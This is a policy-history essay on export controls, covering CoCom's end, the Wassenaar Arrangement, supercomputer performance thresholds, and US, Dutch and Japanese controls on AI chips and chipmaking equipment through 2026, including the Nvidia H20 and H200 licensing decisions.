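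In 1978 Caterpillar had 85 percent of the Soviet market, but by 1984 it had only about 15 percent, the Multinational Monitor (1987) reported, and Komatsu had taken most of the difference. The pipeline sanctions, which were separate from CoCom's list, caused part of the loss, and the wait for American licences caused another part. The Soviet customers did not come back when Reagan lifted the sanctions. General Electric recovered its European customers, but its Italian and West German licensees began looking for other suppliers or developing their own equipment.

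As a remedy, the panel proposed what it called a community of common controls, whose members would apply the same rules to exports to the Soviet bloc and remove most of the barriers among themselves. American firms would then lose fewer sales to allied competitors, and licensing officers could concentrate on goods that mattered. But the National Academies noted that the better such a community worked, the more a country could earn by staying outside and selling freely to both sides. Members could prevent that only by restricting their exports to that country too.

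## 1989–2017: Why CoCom dissolved and what replaced it

In the second half of 1989, the communist governments of Eastern Europe began to fall. The National Academies found that by 1990 West Europeans no longer thought a Warsaw Pact invasion was credible. Most of the West Europeans its panel met wanted to shorten the list of controlled goods but keep controls on very advanced technology. Germany in particular was looking for customers in the East.

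West Germany wanted the deepest cuts. It thought, according to the National Academies, that the members could drop 70 to 90 percent of the industrial list and should treat the Soviet Union like the rest of the bloc, because easier access to technology would help Soviet economic reform. It also objected that Washington could use its veto to reverse any relaxation, which discouraged companies from investing. Unification also made the old rules awkward, because East Germany, a target of the embargo for four decades, became part of a member country in October 1990.

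The United States moved more slowly in the same direction. It proposed changes to the lists in May 1990. Meeting in Paris on 6 and 7 June, the members accepted a British plan to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list" of essential strategic items. They also deleted 30 items immediately, a minister told the British Parliament (Hansard, 1990). Poland, Hungary and Czechoslovakia received easier treatment in limited areas.

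The 17 members, who now included Australia, adopted the core list on 23 May 1991. According to the White House's *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (1991), it halved the remaining controls, after a 33 percent cut the previous June. Together the two cuts left about a third of the original list. The new list lifted controls on most of the computers that the United States exported, but kept them on items thought essential to the gap between Western and Soviet-made weapons, which the Gulf War had just demonstrated. Poland, Czechoslovakia and Hungary, all former targets of the embargo, had by then agreed to stop Western technology from passing through them to the Soviet Union, its main target.

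CoCom continued after the Soviet Union dissolved in December 1991. It turned towards preventing the spread of weapons to other countries, and began working with its former targets through a new CoCom Cooperation Forum. Accounts differ on who decided to end it. *The Reincarnation of CoCom* (Lipson 1999) cites American officials who traced the decision to a meeting between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, and a journalist who wrote that Germany had demanded CoCom's end as soon as the Soviet Union broke up. In mid-1993 the United States proposed a broader arrangement to its allies. The members agreed in The Hague on 16 November to close CoCom, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. Its successor was not ready, so during the interval, which some called "NoCom", governments went on applying the CoCom lists at their own discretion.

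### Three explanations and the dates

The disappearance of the Soviet threat only partly explains why CoCom dissolved. It explains the closure better than the earlier cuts, because the members removed about two-thirds of the controls while the Soviet Union still existed. It also doesn't explain why the members chose not to keep an embargo on China alone, which was still under communist rule and still a target in 1993. NATO lost the same enemy and survived. The explanation works only if we add Lipson's point that the United States had come to see its embargo as an obstacle to market reform in both Russia and China.

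Commercial pressure explains the cuts of 1990 and 1991 well, but it explains the closure less well, because the Europeans already had the shorter list they had asked for and lost much less trade by keeping the remaining controls. By 1993, however, the American government, which had always wanted the most controls, had commercial reasons of its own to want fewer. Clinton had criticised his predecessor for neglecting economic security, and in late September 1993 his administration published an export strategy that proposed raising the limit on supercomputers roughly tenfold. The members agreed to close CoCom less than seven weeks later.

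The control lists first began to shrink because technology was spreading. The United States lifted controls on early personal computers, such as the IBM PC-XT, in January 1985, two months before Mikhail Gorbachev came to power. Factories around the world were making them by the million, and no government could keep track of them. Newly industrialising countries outside CoCom were also learning to make controlled goods. The National Academies concluded that the members would have to either lift controls on those goods or bring the new suppliers into the system. This pressure would have continued if the Cold War had gone on, but it did not require abolishing CoCom.

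Commerce and the spread of technology probably account for most of the removals from CoCom's control lists by 1991, while the end of the Soviet Union explains why nobody, not even the United States, fought to save the committee.

CoCom's members cooperated more after the Soviet threat faded. Cupitt and Grillot (1997), in *COCOM Is Dead, Long Live COCOM*, sorted the members' cooperative behaviour into six categories, compared 1985–89 with 1990–94, and found an increase in every category. They credit a shared identity as liberal democracies. That may not be the explanation, because cooperation is easier when the control list is short and few members want to sell the goods on it, and some of the improvement came from the enforcement reforms of 1988. Even so, the finding is hard to reconcile with the view that these governments cooperated only out of fear of the Soviet Union.

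### The Wassenaar Arrangement

CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, took its name from the suburb of The Hague where diplomats negotiated it. The main dispute was over whether to include Russia. Moscow had contracts to sell Iran submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft, and in December 1994 the United States reportedly wanted to start the arrangement without Russia. The Europeans and Japan cared less about Iran and thought an arrangement without such a large arms supplier would be useless. Washington gave way in June 1995. Russia joined that September, together with Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic and Slovakia, and by July 1996 there were 33 founding members, according to the arrangement's history.

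The members kept much of CoCom's system. They share one list of arms and another of dual-use goods, with stricter reporting for the sensitive items. Each government applies the lists through its own laws. But the founding document states that the arrangement "will not be directed against any state or group of states". In practice the members regarded Iran, Iraq, Libya and North Korea as dangerous buyers, although France and Germany resisted naming targets such as Iran and Iraq. China, which was not a member, was not a target either.

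The other large change was that members lost their veto over each other's sales. Suppose the United States refuses to let a company sell a machine tool to some country, and Germany then licenses an essentially identical one. In CoCom, a single objection would have stopped the German sale. Under the Wassenaar rules, Germany only has to tell the United States within 60 days of approving the licence, and only if the American refusal was less than three years old. Members still change the control lists by consensus, so Russia could block changes after 2022.

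Even the duty to report caused a crisis at the first full meeting, in April 1996. Russia wanted to report such sales only after completing them, and the Americans refused to continue until Russia agreed to give earlier notice. According to one account of the talks, Moscow also wanted to use other countries' refusals as sales leads. A refusal identifies a customer who has money but no supplier, so an agreement among competitors to share refusals can lead to the sales it is meant to discourage.

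Lipson argues that the members disagreed about what kind of problem they were solving. The Americans saw something like the prisoner's dilemma, so they wanted monitoring and penalties. The Europeans thought that governments mainly needed to coordinate their policies, and that penalties would do harm. The European view prevailed, perhaps because, without a common enemy, the joint security benefit was too small to justify policing one another. Only half the members reported their dual-use sales in the first information exchange, in September 1996, though participation improved the next year. The allies had these rules in common when the United States began tightening its controls on China in 2018.

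### Supercomputers and the rising threshold

American and Japanese controls on supercomputers are the closest precedent for today's limits on AI chips. In the early 1980s only these two countries made the machines, which were valuable for designing nuclear weapons, breaking codes and hunting submarines. In 1984 they agreed to coordinate sales to countries that CoCom did not cover. A buyer might have to accept round-the-clock surveillance of the computer, audits of its activity and limits on who could use it.

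Controls on powerful computers worked well at first. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995), a Stanford study commissioned by the US government, judged that they had been "effective beyond reasonable expectations" during the Cold War, with few known cases of the Soviet bloc secretly obtaining and using such a machine. The machines were large, few were built, and they needed the manufacturer's help for years.

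The two governments began with about ten named models. In 1991 they changed to a performance threshold, above which a machine needed a special licence and safeguards. Officials measured performance in millions of theoretical operations per second (Mtops), calculated from the hardware alone. The number was easy to work out from a specification sheet, but it took almost no account of software or of how quickly separate computers could exchange data.

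From 1996 the United States also sorted countries into four tiers. Close allies could buy anything, while countries such as Iran could buy almost nothing. China, Russia, India and Pakistan were in the third tier, where the threshold determined which computers needed a licence. McLoughlin and Fergusson (2006), in *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy*, and the Stanford study give these values:

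| Date | Threshold in Mtops | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Joint US–Japanese definition of a supercomputer |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition |
| January 1996 | 7,000 (2,000 for military buyers) | US sales to third-tier countries |
| July 1999 | 12,300 (6,500 for military buyers) | The same |
| February 2000 | 20,000 for civilian buyers | The same |
| August 2000 | 28,000 | The same, for all buyers |
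| January 2001 | 85,000 | The same |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | The same |

Between January 1996 and January 2002 the threshold for civilian buyers rose 27-fold, which means that it doubled about every 15 months.

American computer makers pushed for much of this loosening. In 1993 the US government wanted a threshold of 2,000 Mtops, but Japan would accept only 1,500. The Wisconsin Project's *Japan Should Refuse American Pressure to Decontrol Supercomputers*, which argues for keeping the controls, reports that in 1995 the State Department proposed leaving the accord unless Japan agreed to an "acceptable" level. In CoCom, the United States had usually wanted stricter controls than its allies, but here it wanted looser ones. As with exceptions in the 1970s, American firms dominated the market and had the most to gain.

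### Why the threshold kept rising

Lobbying alone would not have moved the threshold so far. Goodman and colleagues defined a workable range for it. The floor was the performance of the most powerful computer that nobody could realistically keep from a determined buyer, because it was small enough to ship and dealers sold it in large numbers. The ceiling was the computing power needed for the least demanding military task that required a machine above that floor. In mid-1995 they put the floor at 4,000 to 5,000 Mtops and found the first group of such tasks, in weapons research and development, at about 7,000. A threshold of 6,000 would therefore have covered the computers those tasks needed without restricting machines that were already beyond control.

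They expected the gap to close quickly, with the floor reaching about 7,500 Mtops by late 1996 or 1997 and passing 16,000 before 2000. That would overtake both the research tasks and a group of military operations tasks that began at about 10,000. The requirements of the military tasks did not rise to keep pace. The computing needed for a given problem tends to fall as programmers find better methods, and engineers had designed the F-22, the most advanced American fighter, on a Cray rated at just 958 Mtops.

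The floor rose because ordinary processors improved. By 1995 a workstation with one processor could match or beat a single-processor supercomputer of the late 1980s. Manufacturers then put several processors in one machine, and customers could add more by plugging in boards. A buyer could therefore import a computer below the threshold and upgrade it past the threshold later. Manufacturers replaced their models every 18 months to two years and sold them through dealers, and as a result no single company often knew where a machine had ended up.

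The government had to revise the threshold because it covered products that no one regarded as supercomputers. In 1993 the limit of 195 Mtops applied to workstations. The limit of 190,000 Mtops adopted in 2002 matched the rating of a popular server with 32 of Intel's new Itanium processors. By 2004 new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 Mtops, so many would have needed a licence for export to China under the 1996 civilian limit.

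Buyers could also link many small machines into a cluster that shared one calculation. India used a similar approach inside a single computer. Johnston (1998), in *U.S. Export Control Policy in the High Performance Computer Sector*, recounts how an American application to sell India a Cray supercomputer stalled in review until the deal collapsed in 1993. India had meanwhile built the Param 8600 from 64 nodes that combined commercially available Western processors. Its theoretical peak speed was about nine times that of the original Cray-1. American exporters called the case a horror story, while supporters of the controls replied that the delay had set back Indian work on nuclear weapons.

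The comparison somewhat overstates the Param's performance, because a program written for one fast processor runs badly on dozens of slower ones until somebody rewrites it. The Indian centre responsible for the Param employed more than a hundred software developers, many of whom did that kind of work. Even after the hardware had become easy to get, denial still meant that the buyer needed time and skilled labour to adapt programs, though each program needed adapting only once.

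A Russian purchase showed how a buyer could get around limits on computer performance by linking several smaller machines. In February 1997 Russia's atomic energy minister announced that his ministry had acquired several computers from the American company Silicon Graphics, without an export licence, for the nuclear weapons laboratory Chelyabinsk-70. Press reports put their performance at about 4,500 Mtops, above the limit for military buyers but below the one for civilians. Congress's auditors calculated that the laboratory could link them to reach 9,000 or even 14,000 Mtops. The 1996 rules left the exporter to decide whether a buyer was military or civilian. Silicon Graphics said Russian officials had told it the machines were for environmental science, although the laboratory's own website described its work on nuclear explosives.

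Congress reacted in late 1997 by requiring exporters to notify the government before selling a computer above 2,000 Mtops to a third-tier country. It also required officials to check on each computer after delivery. By January 2002 about 700 of these checks were overdue, some on computers no longer advanced enough to need controls.

Foreign competition had little to do with the weakening of computer export controls. GAO's *Export Controls*, a 1998 review by Congress's auditors, found that third-tier countries could not freely buy computers above 2,000 Mtops from foreign suppliers, and that American manufacturers reported no sales lost to foreign competitors there. The supplier countries held together, but the controls still weakened because their own companies were selling the components to ordinary customers worldwide. Diplomacy could not have solved that problem. Keeping the threshold low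 would have meant licensing a large part of the computer trade, whereas raising it cut American licence applications from 459 in the 1995 fiscal year to 125 in 1997 (GAO 1998).

By 2001 Congress's auditors, a Pentagon advisory board and the think tank CSIS had all recommended dropping Mtops as a measure. CSIS doubted that any replacement would work, since performance now depended on how well a buyer could connect and program many ordinary machines. Others suggested restricting the network equipment that joined them, but much of it was cheap and available from several countries. In December 2005 the Wassenaar members approved a new formula, based on trillions of calculations a second, which was a more current measure of a single machine's speed, but buyers could still link machines that each fell below the limit.

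## 2018–January 2025: Controls on AI chips and the machines that make them

Before 2018 the United States sold China much of what it needed to build a chip industry. American exports of chipmaking equipment to China rose from $1.4 billion in 2014, the year Beijing announced its plan for a world-leading industry, to $6.8 billion in 2021, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Washington blocked sales of the best processors to customers with open military ties, but commercial buyers could buy the same chips, and shell companies passed some on to the Chinese military.

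The United States returned to technology denial by targeting individual companies. In 2018 Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act, which gave the president broad power over exports with no expiry date. The first Trump administration banned the telecoms company ZTE from buying American products to punish it for breaking US sanctions on Iran and North Korea, then lifted the ban within months after ZTE paid a fine. The measures against Huawei were closer to CoCom's purpose. *Hard Then, Harder Now* describes them as a sustained effort to keep Huawei's equipment out of the world's 5G mobile networks.

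The main instrument was the Entity List, a register of foreign companies and people that American firms need a licence to supply. After Huawei was listed, it could still get chips that it designed itself and TSMC made in Taiwan. In May 2020 the Commerce Department therefore extended the foreign direct product rule to any firm that used American technology, software or equipment to make chips for Huawei. TSMC relied heavily on American machines, so it had to stop making Huawei's chips. By then Huawei had bought enough American chips to last several years.

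Controls on named companies were easy to get around. In November 2020 Huawei sold its Honor phone business to a consortium backed by the Chinese government. Honor reportedly took some of Huawei's research teams, and because Washington never listed Honor, it could buy American technology again. The US government also licensed many sales to listed companies. It listed the chipmaker SMIC in December 2020, but would refuse licences by default only for equipment "uniquely required" to make chips of the 10-nanometre generation or newer. *Selling the Forges of the Future*, the House Select Committee on the CCP's investigation of equipment sales, found that one manufacturer had applied for 196 licences to supply SMIC and its affiliates in 2021–24. The government approved 110 and refused 22. Most of the approved equipment was probably for older chips, but much of that equipment also works for newer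 ones.

### October 2022: controls on a whole country

In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, announced that the United States would seek "as large a lead as possible" in key technologies, according to CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall*. American policy had been to stay a couple of generations ahead. Under that policy, a country can sell its older products whenever a new one appears, much as the Bucy Report recommended in 1976. But if it wants the largest possible lead, it has no reason to raise its export limits, and fixed limits become stricter as the technology advances.

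The Bureau of Industry and Security issued the rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), on 7 October. The bureau cited China's military modernisation, nuclear weapons work and surveillance of citizens. It also argued that China's policy of merging civilian and military industry had made it too hard to tell who would use an item, so the new controls applied to the whole country.

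For processors, officials multiplied a chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, by the number of bits in each operation. Nvidia's A100 could perform 312 trillion 16-bit operations a second, which gives 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. A chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The supercomputer limits of the 1990s had failed partly because they ignored how well a buyer could connect many machines, and AI developers train large models on thousands of connected chips. But because the new control applied only to chips that reached both limits, a manufacturer could avoid it by reducing either number.

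The rule also covered the factories. Under the thresholds in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items*, suppliers needed a licence to equip any Chinese plant that made one of three things:

- processors and other logic chips of the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or newer
- working memory (DRAM) with features of 18 nanometres or less
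- storage memory (NAND) with 128 or more layers

Licences for Chinese-owned plants faced a presumption of denial, which in practice amounted to a ban.

The most unusual rule required American citizens, residents and companies to get a licence before giving such plants any help, even if every item involved was foreign. Until then, the United States had restricted its citizens' work mainly where they knew it would contribute to weapons of mass destruction or to foreign military intelligence. The government reasoned that supporting advanced chip production in China could amount to supporting such weapons.

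The controls on machines took effect immediately, those on services after five days and those on chips after two weeks. GAO's *Advanced Semiconductor Export Controls* explains that officials began enforcing the rule before the public comment period ended, partly to prevent stockpiling. The speed also meant that Washington acted without its allies. It had briefed them, but none had a matching rule ready. One American official told Reuters that the controls would "lose effectiveness over time" if other countries did not join.

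### Nvidia's chips for China and the rules of October 2023

Nvidia quickly designed two processors for Chinese customers, the A800 and the H800. It cut the speed of the link between chips from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, so the export control did not cover them. The Commerce Department later judged them nearly as good as the originals for training AI models. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained its R1 model, which startled American investors in January 2025, on H800s, which Nvidia could legally sell to China until October 2023.

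The rules of 17 October 2023 dropped the test of how fast a chip exchanged data with other chips, so any data-centre chip scoring 4,800 or more needed a licence. They also set lower limits for chips with a high performance density, which is the score divided by the chip's area. Otherwise, a manufacturer could have split a large processor into several small ones that each fell below the limit. The rules extended the licence requirement to many other countries from which chips might go on to China, and to the foreign branches of companies with headquarters in China. A companion rule extended the controls to more types of chipmaking machine.

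Nvidia adapted again with the H20, which had less processing power but fast memory, making it well suited to running trained models. At one point it told investors that it expected to sell more than a million H20s in China in 2024, for $12 billion. Ordinary computers had passed the American limit in the 1990s as they improved, whereas Nvidia was now designing chips to fall just short of it. The government took about a year to correct the rules each time.

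### Japan and the Netherlands join

The controls on machines had a larger gap, because ASML and Tokyo Electron were not American. The Netherlands was already refusing to let ASML sell EUV machines to China. CSIS's *Balancing the Ledger* expected that refusal to rule out Chinese production of 2- and 3-nanometre chips. But by July 2022 at the latest, SMIC was selling 7-nanometre chips made with the older DUV machines, which China could still buy freely. It used multipatterning, in which a machine prints one layer of a chip in several passes. This is slower and produces more defective chips.

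In January 2023 the United States, Japan and the Netherlands reached an understanding on equipment controls but did not publish its terms. Kilcrease (2025), in *Choking on Export Controls?*, credits persistent diplomacy, long technical consultations and the goodwill Washington had built by working with its allies on sanctions against Russia. The three countries could not have worked through the Wassenaar Arrangement, because adding an item to its control lists can take three years and Russia could block it.

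The two governments announced their plans in March 2023. Japan used a 1949 trade law to require licences for 23 types of equipment, starting in July. The Dutch rule took effect in September and covered advanced machines, including some for DUV lithography. It relied on an article of EU law that lets a member state control unlisted goods for reasons of public security. Neither rule named China as its target, and Japan chose not to adopt a presumption that it would refuse applications.

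Chinese firms therefore had about nine months after the American rule to buy Japanese machines, and eleven to buy Dutch ones. A Financial Times analysis of customs data, cited by CSIS, found that China imported $5 billion of chipmaking equipment in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022. Most of it came from the Netherlands and Japan. The figures include equipment for older chips, which no country was restricting and which Chinese manufacturers wanted anyway, so not all of the increase was stockpiling. But the timing suggests that some of it was, since these were the last months before the allied rules began to take effect.

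### What China went on buying

The buying continued after the Dutch rule began, because the rule covered only the better DUV machines. In late 2023 the Dutch government restricted three ASML models, the NXT:2000i, 2050i and 2100i. Chinese orders for the two newest then fell to zero. But Chinese orders for the next model down, the NXT:1980i, nearly tripled between 2023 and 2024. The United States required a licence for that machine only if it was going to certain advanced plants, although it can also make 7-nanometre chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP calculated the share of ASML's lithography machines, by number, that went to China:

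| Type of machine | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immersion DUV, for finer patterns | 26% | 45% | 70% |
| Dry, for older chips | 36% | 52% | 64% |
| All lithography | 29% | 44% | 59% |

China's share of ASML's 2024 sales was lower when measured by revenue, at 36 percent, because the EUV machines ASML sold elsewhere cost far more. Chinese customers spent $38 billion with the world's five largest equipment makers in 2024, 66 percent more than in 2022.

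The committee also compared sales to Chinese companies that were on an American government blacklist at the time. Between 2022 and 2024, the three American manufacturers reduced theirs by 56 percent, to $786 million, while ASML and Tokyo Electron more than tripled theirs, to $2.98 billion and $1.23 billion. The committee, which was arguing for much wider bans, stressed that it had not found any of these sales to be illegal. Some of the blacklists restrict only investment or defence contracts.

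Tokyo Electron competes directly with American firms, so its figures resemble the outcome in the suppliers' game where one country abstains and another takes the order. ASML's sales took little business from American firms, because no American company makes comparable lithography machines, but they did reduce the security benefit that American firms were giving up sales to gain.

### What allied governments could forbid

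Some of the difference between American and allied controls came from the law. This comparison draws on the survey of allied powers by CSIS:

| Power | United States | Allied suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| Control items outside the international lists | Yes | Generally yes |
| Ban a type of chip or machine for all of China | Yes | No, except partly in Taiwan |
| Blacklist named companies | Entity List | EU states have to use sanctions. Japan, South Korea and Taiwan have narrower powers. |
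| Control ordinary items because of their use in advanced chipmaking | Yes | Mostly only for weapons and military uses |
| Stop citizens from assisting advanced chip plants | Yes | Not through export law, though South Korea and Taiwan use other laws |
| Control foreign-made goods | Foreign direct product rule | No real equivalent |

Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, told the Senate in February 2023 that Dutch and Japanese engineers could go on working in Chinese plants that American engineers had to leave. Dutch and Japanese companies, he said, could also supply firms on the Entity List and sell parts to Chinese manufacturers of chipmaking equipment.

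Export controls without extraterritorial reach also let restricted goods through. When Japan tightened controls on exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Japanese firms legally kept supplying their customers by moving production to their South Korean subsidiaries.

The law is only part of the explanation. Japan and the Netherlands wrote their 2023 rules under powers they already had, and could have done so sooner or included more machines. CSIS leaves open whether to blame poor American diplomacy or a lack of will in the allied governments. Those governments' export offices were also smaller and less able to check how a buyer would use a machine.

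### Waivers for Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC

The rule of October 2022 also affected allied companies that already made chips in China. Samsung and SK Hynix produced memory there, and TSMC had a plant in Nanjing. Applied strictly, the rule would have stopped these plants from replacing their machines, so it provided for case-by-case decisions on plants whose owners had headquarters in friendly countries. The three companies received one-year waivers, which the United States later made open-ended. For Samsung and SK Hynix, it did this through the validated end-user programme, which since 2007 had let approved sites in China receive listed goods without individual licences.

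The waivers worked like the side payments in the suppliers' game. They spared South Korea and Taiwan the loss of factories worth billions of dollars and cost the United States no money, but they allowed advanced American equipment to keep entering China, under the control of companies that Washington trusted. They also left the factories' owners dependent on a permission that Washington could withdraw, as it did at the end of 2025 before issuing annual licences instead.

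### December 2024: memory and machines from third countries

By late 2024 the controls had slowed SMIC without stopping it. CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration’s Updated Export Controls* reported that the company had once expected to process hundreds of thousands of 7-nanometre wafers (the silicon discs on which it makes chips) a month but was stuck in the low tens of thousands. DeepSeek's chief executive said that money had never been the firm's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". These results describe China's industry as it was two years before December 2026, so they are weak evidence about how long the shortage could last.

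The rules of 2 December 2024 addressed three gaps. The first was memory. Earlier rules had restricted processors but let Chinese firms buy large amounts of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and Huawei was getting its supply from foreign manufacturers, mainly Samsung. The new rules set limits on memory bandwidth density, the data a stack of memory can move each second divided by its area. According to CSIS, they banned exports to all of China of memory above 3.3 gigabytes a second per square millimetre. This still allowed HBM2, which dates from 2016, for customers who did not use it for AI, but blocked everything newer. The ban did not apply to memory that a manufacturer had already attached to a processor, so Nvidia could still sell the H20.

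Chinese buyers had plenty of warning about the controls on HBM. Reuters reported in late July 2024 that they were likely, and Chinese firms were stockpiling HBM by early August. CXMT, the main Chinese manufacturer of working memory, had reportedly begun buying equipment in February to make its own HBM.

Another gap in the controls was machines that could make both old and new chips. The United States controlled these only for particular plants and uses, and the research firm SemiAnalysis alleged that SMIC was ordering them for 28-nanometre production and installing them on its 7-nanometre lines. The government added 140 companies to the Entity List and controlled more types of equipment used in multipatterning. Like CoCom, the system depended on sellers to question their customers, and the government gave exporters eight new warning signs to check, such as an order for advanced equipment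 from a plant that made only older chips.

CXMT was not among the 140. It had nearly tripled its capacity in two years and was buying large amounts of equipment. An unconfirmed report in DigiTimes, a Taiwanese trade publication, claimed that Japan had argued strongly against listing it.

The remaining gap was equipment made in countries outside the understanding with Japan and the Netherlands, including by American firms in places such as Malaysia. To close it, the United States extended its claim of legal authority over foreign-made goods further than ever before.

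### How American law reaches a foreign machine

Suppose a South Korean company builds a $5 million machine that deposits thin films on silicon and wants to sell it to a chip plant in China. The machine's controller contains one American chip that costs $50.

Before December 2024, the company could probably have sold the machine without US permission. Under the de minimis rule, a foreign product that contains controlled American parts falls under US export law only if those parts exceed a set share of its value, usually 25 percent. In this machine, they make up 0.001 percent. The foreign direct product rule depends instead on how a product was made. It could apply if the machine, or essential equipment in the factory that made it, was the direct product of American technology or software. A machine designed and built in South Korea might meet neither condition.

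The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) added a third possibility, that the product contains something made in such a factory. For this machine, the new test has four steps:

1. The exporter checks whether the machine is one of the listed types.
2. It checks the destination. The most advanced types need a licence for anywhere in China, and a longer list needs one only for plants that the government has named.
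3. It checks for chips. American tools are so common in chip factories that officials presume every chip was made with at least one, so a single chip is enough wherever it came from. The 25 percent minimum no longer protects the machine either.
4. It checks for an exemption. The United States exempted 33 countries, including Japan and most EU members, and any other country that adopted equivalent controls. South Korea was not on the list.

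The company therefore needs an American licence. A Japanese competitor would need one to ship the same machine from Malaysia, but not from Japan. CSIS noted that the logic could cover every chipmaking machine, including Chinese ones, though Washington did not expect Chinese firms in China to comply.

The 2024 rule was more careful than Reagan's pipeline sanctions of 1982, which allied governments told their firms to defy. It exempted countries that ran their own controls and put pressure on those that did not. It also put pressure on the exempt countries, because Washington could revoke their exemptions. Rhodium Group's *Slaying Self-Reliance* named Germany, which had resisted matching the American controls, as a country that might lose its exemption.

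Some governments may even have preferred the pressure. CSIS suggested that South Korea might choose to stay under the American rule instead of adopting its own, because it could then tell Beijing that it had no choice, which can be safer for a country that fears retaliation. ASML had been threatening to leave the Netherlands, and the rule also removed a reason for it to move production somewhere with looser laws.

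### The AI diffusion rule

In its last days, the Biden administration targeted the customers and countries through which China might still get computing power. Huawei had used other design firms as fronts to order AI processors from TSMC. In response, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) required chip manufacturers and packaging companies to run stricter checks on the firms that place such orders.

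The AI diffusion rule, published on 15 January 2025, was far more ambitious. It required a licence to export advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and then divided countries into three tiers:

| Tier | Countries | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| I | The United States and 18 partners, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan | Exempt from licensing |
| II | Most of the world | Licences available, mainly through approved data centres, with a limit on the total computing power each company could install in each country |
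| III | China, Russia, North Korea and others under US arms embargoes | Presumption of denial |

The rule also controlled model weights for the first time. It covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations but exempted those with published weights, since anyone could already download them.

CoCom had restricted sales to its enemies and watched for leaks through neutral countries. The diffusion rule would have rationed computing power even to friendly countries, because Chinese developers could rent it there or have chips forwarded to China. Poland, Portugal and several other NATO members were in the second tier. The European Commission objected that the rule divided the EU's single market, and argued that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States rather than a security risk. Poland's government called the decision unjustified. Nvidia and other American suppliers, which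 would have lost sales in dozens of countries, opposed the rule too.

Companies had until 15 May, 120 days, to prepare. Two days before the deadline, the Trump administration announced it was withdrawing the rule, partly because it would have damaged relations with second-tier countries. The administration told officials not to enforce the rule and promised a replacement, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. The withdrawal also ended the control on model weights and the planned limits on Chinese use of data centres in third countries. The earlier controls on chips and machines for China remained in force, but the new administration was willing to bargain over them.

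## 2025–2026: Licensed chip sales, Chinese retaliation and the MATCH Act

In April 2025 the Trump administration told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, the chip it had designed to fall just short of the 2023 limits. The government issued no licences, so the order worked as a ban, and Nvidia wrote off $4.5 billion of inventory and supply contracts. But in July the government promised licences for the H20 and for the MI308, a similar chip from Nvidia's American competitor AMD.

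The chips did not change between April and July, but in that time China cut back its exports of rare-earth magnets. Although Washington had justified restricting the chips on security grounds, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the licences were part of the agreement to get the magnets back.

In August Trump announced that Nvidia and AMD would pay the government 15 percent of their revenue from these sales. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles. The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and federal law bars the Bureau of Industry and Security from charging for considering or issuing export licences. The payment is also hard to explain as security policy, because taking 15 percent of the price does not make a dangerous chip safer to sell to China, and a safe chip should not need a licence.

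### The H200 and its conditions

On 8 December 2025 Trump went further and said that Nvidia could sell the H200 to approved Chinese customers if the US government received a 25 percent cut. Washington was now willing to license a chip that its own rules had been written to stop. The H200 can perform about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second and scores about 15,800 on the scale that officials introduced in 2022. That is more than three times the limit of 4,800, while the H20 scores about 2,400.

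The Bureau of Industry and Security set the terms in January 2026. Instead of presuming that it would refuse, it would consider each application for chips up to roughly the H200's class, on several conditions:

- The seller had to show that American customers could get enough of the chip, and that orders for China would not take up factory capacity they needed.
- Sales to China could not exceed half of what the seller had supplied to American customers.
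- An independent laboratory in the United States had to test the chips before they went on to China.
- The seller had to check who the buyer was and who would use the chips, and the buyer could not put them to military use.

The testing also gave the government a way to collect the money. TSMC makes the chips in Taiwan, so they entered the United States for testing on their way to China, and the government charged a 25 percent tariff on arrival that was, at least in form, a tax on imports.

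The last condition depends on enforcement. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the bureau, told a House hearing on 14 July 2026 that its enforcement unit was overburdened and defended a request for an extra $215 million, according to Legis1, which covers Congress.

### Whether the leader had defected

The United States broke no promise to its allies by selling these chips. Its understanding with Japan and the Netherlands covered chipmaking machines, and no agreement required it to consult them about processors. Under CoCom, a sale like this would have needed an exception, which either country could have vetoed.

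The sales still undercut the allies' export controls, because a Chinese company that can buy finished chips from Nvidia has less need for the chipmaking machines that the Netherlands and Japan refuse to sell. In the suppliers' game, the allies were giving up sales and losing part of the security benefit while an American company made sales of its own. The United States had done much the same with computers in the 1970s and supercomputers in the 1990s, when its firms also had the most to gain.

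The administration's main argument was that the chips were old. Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026) reported that the administration told critics they were generations behind the latest technology. This overstated the gap, since Blackwell, the family Nvidia was selling to American customers at the time, was one generation newer than the H200. Officials also argued that Chinese developers who kept using Nvidia's chips would keep writing software for them, and that every order Nvidia won deprived Huawei of money it could spend on developing a better chip.

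Opponents worried that China would use the chips to speed up its own AI industry. The disagreement is largely about whether imported chips replace Chinese ones or add to them. If Huawei could make as many processors as its customers wanted, orders for Nvidia chips would take business from Huawei and leave China with about the same amount of computing power. But if a shortage of memory and factory capacity limits Huawei's output, Huawei can sell everything it makes anyway, and each imported chip adds to China's computing power. The evidence on Chinese memory supply suggests that imports do add to the total, at least for 2026.

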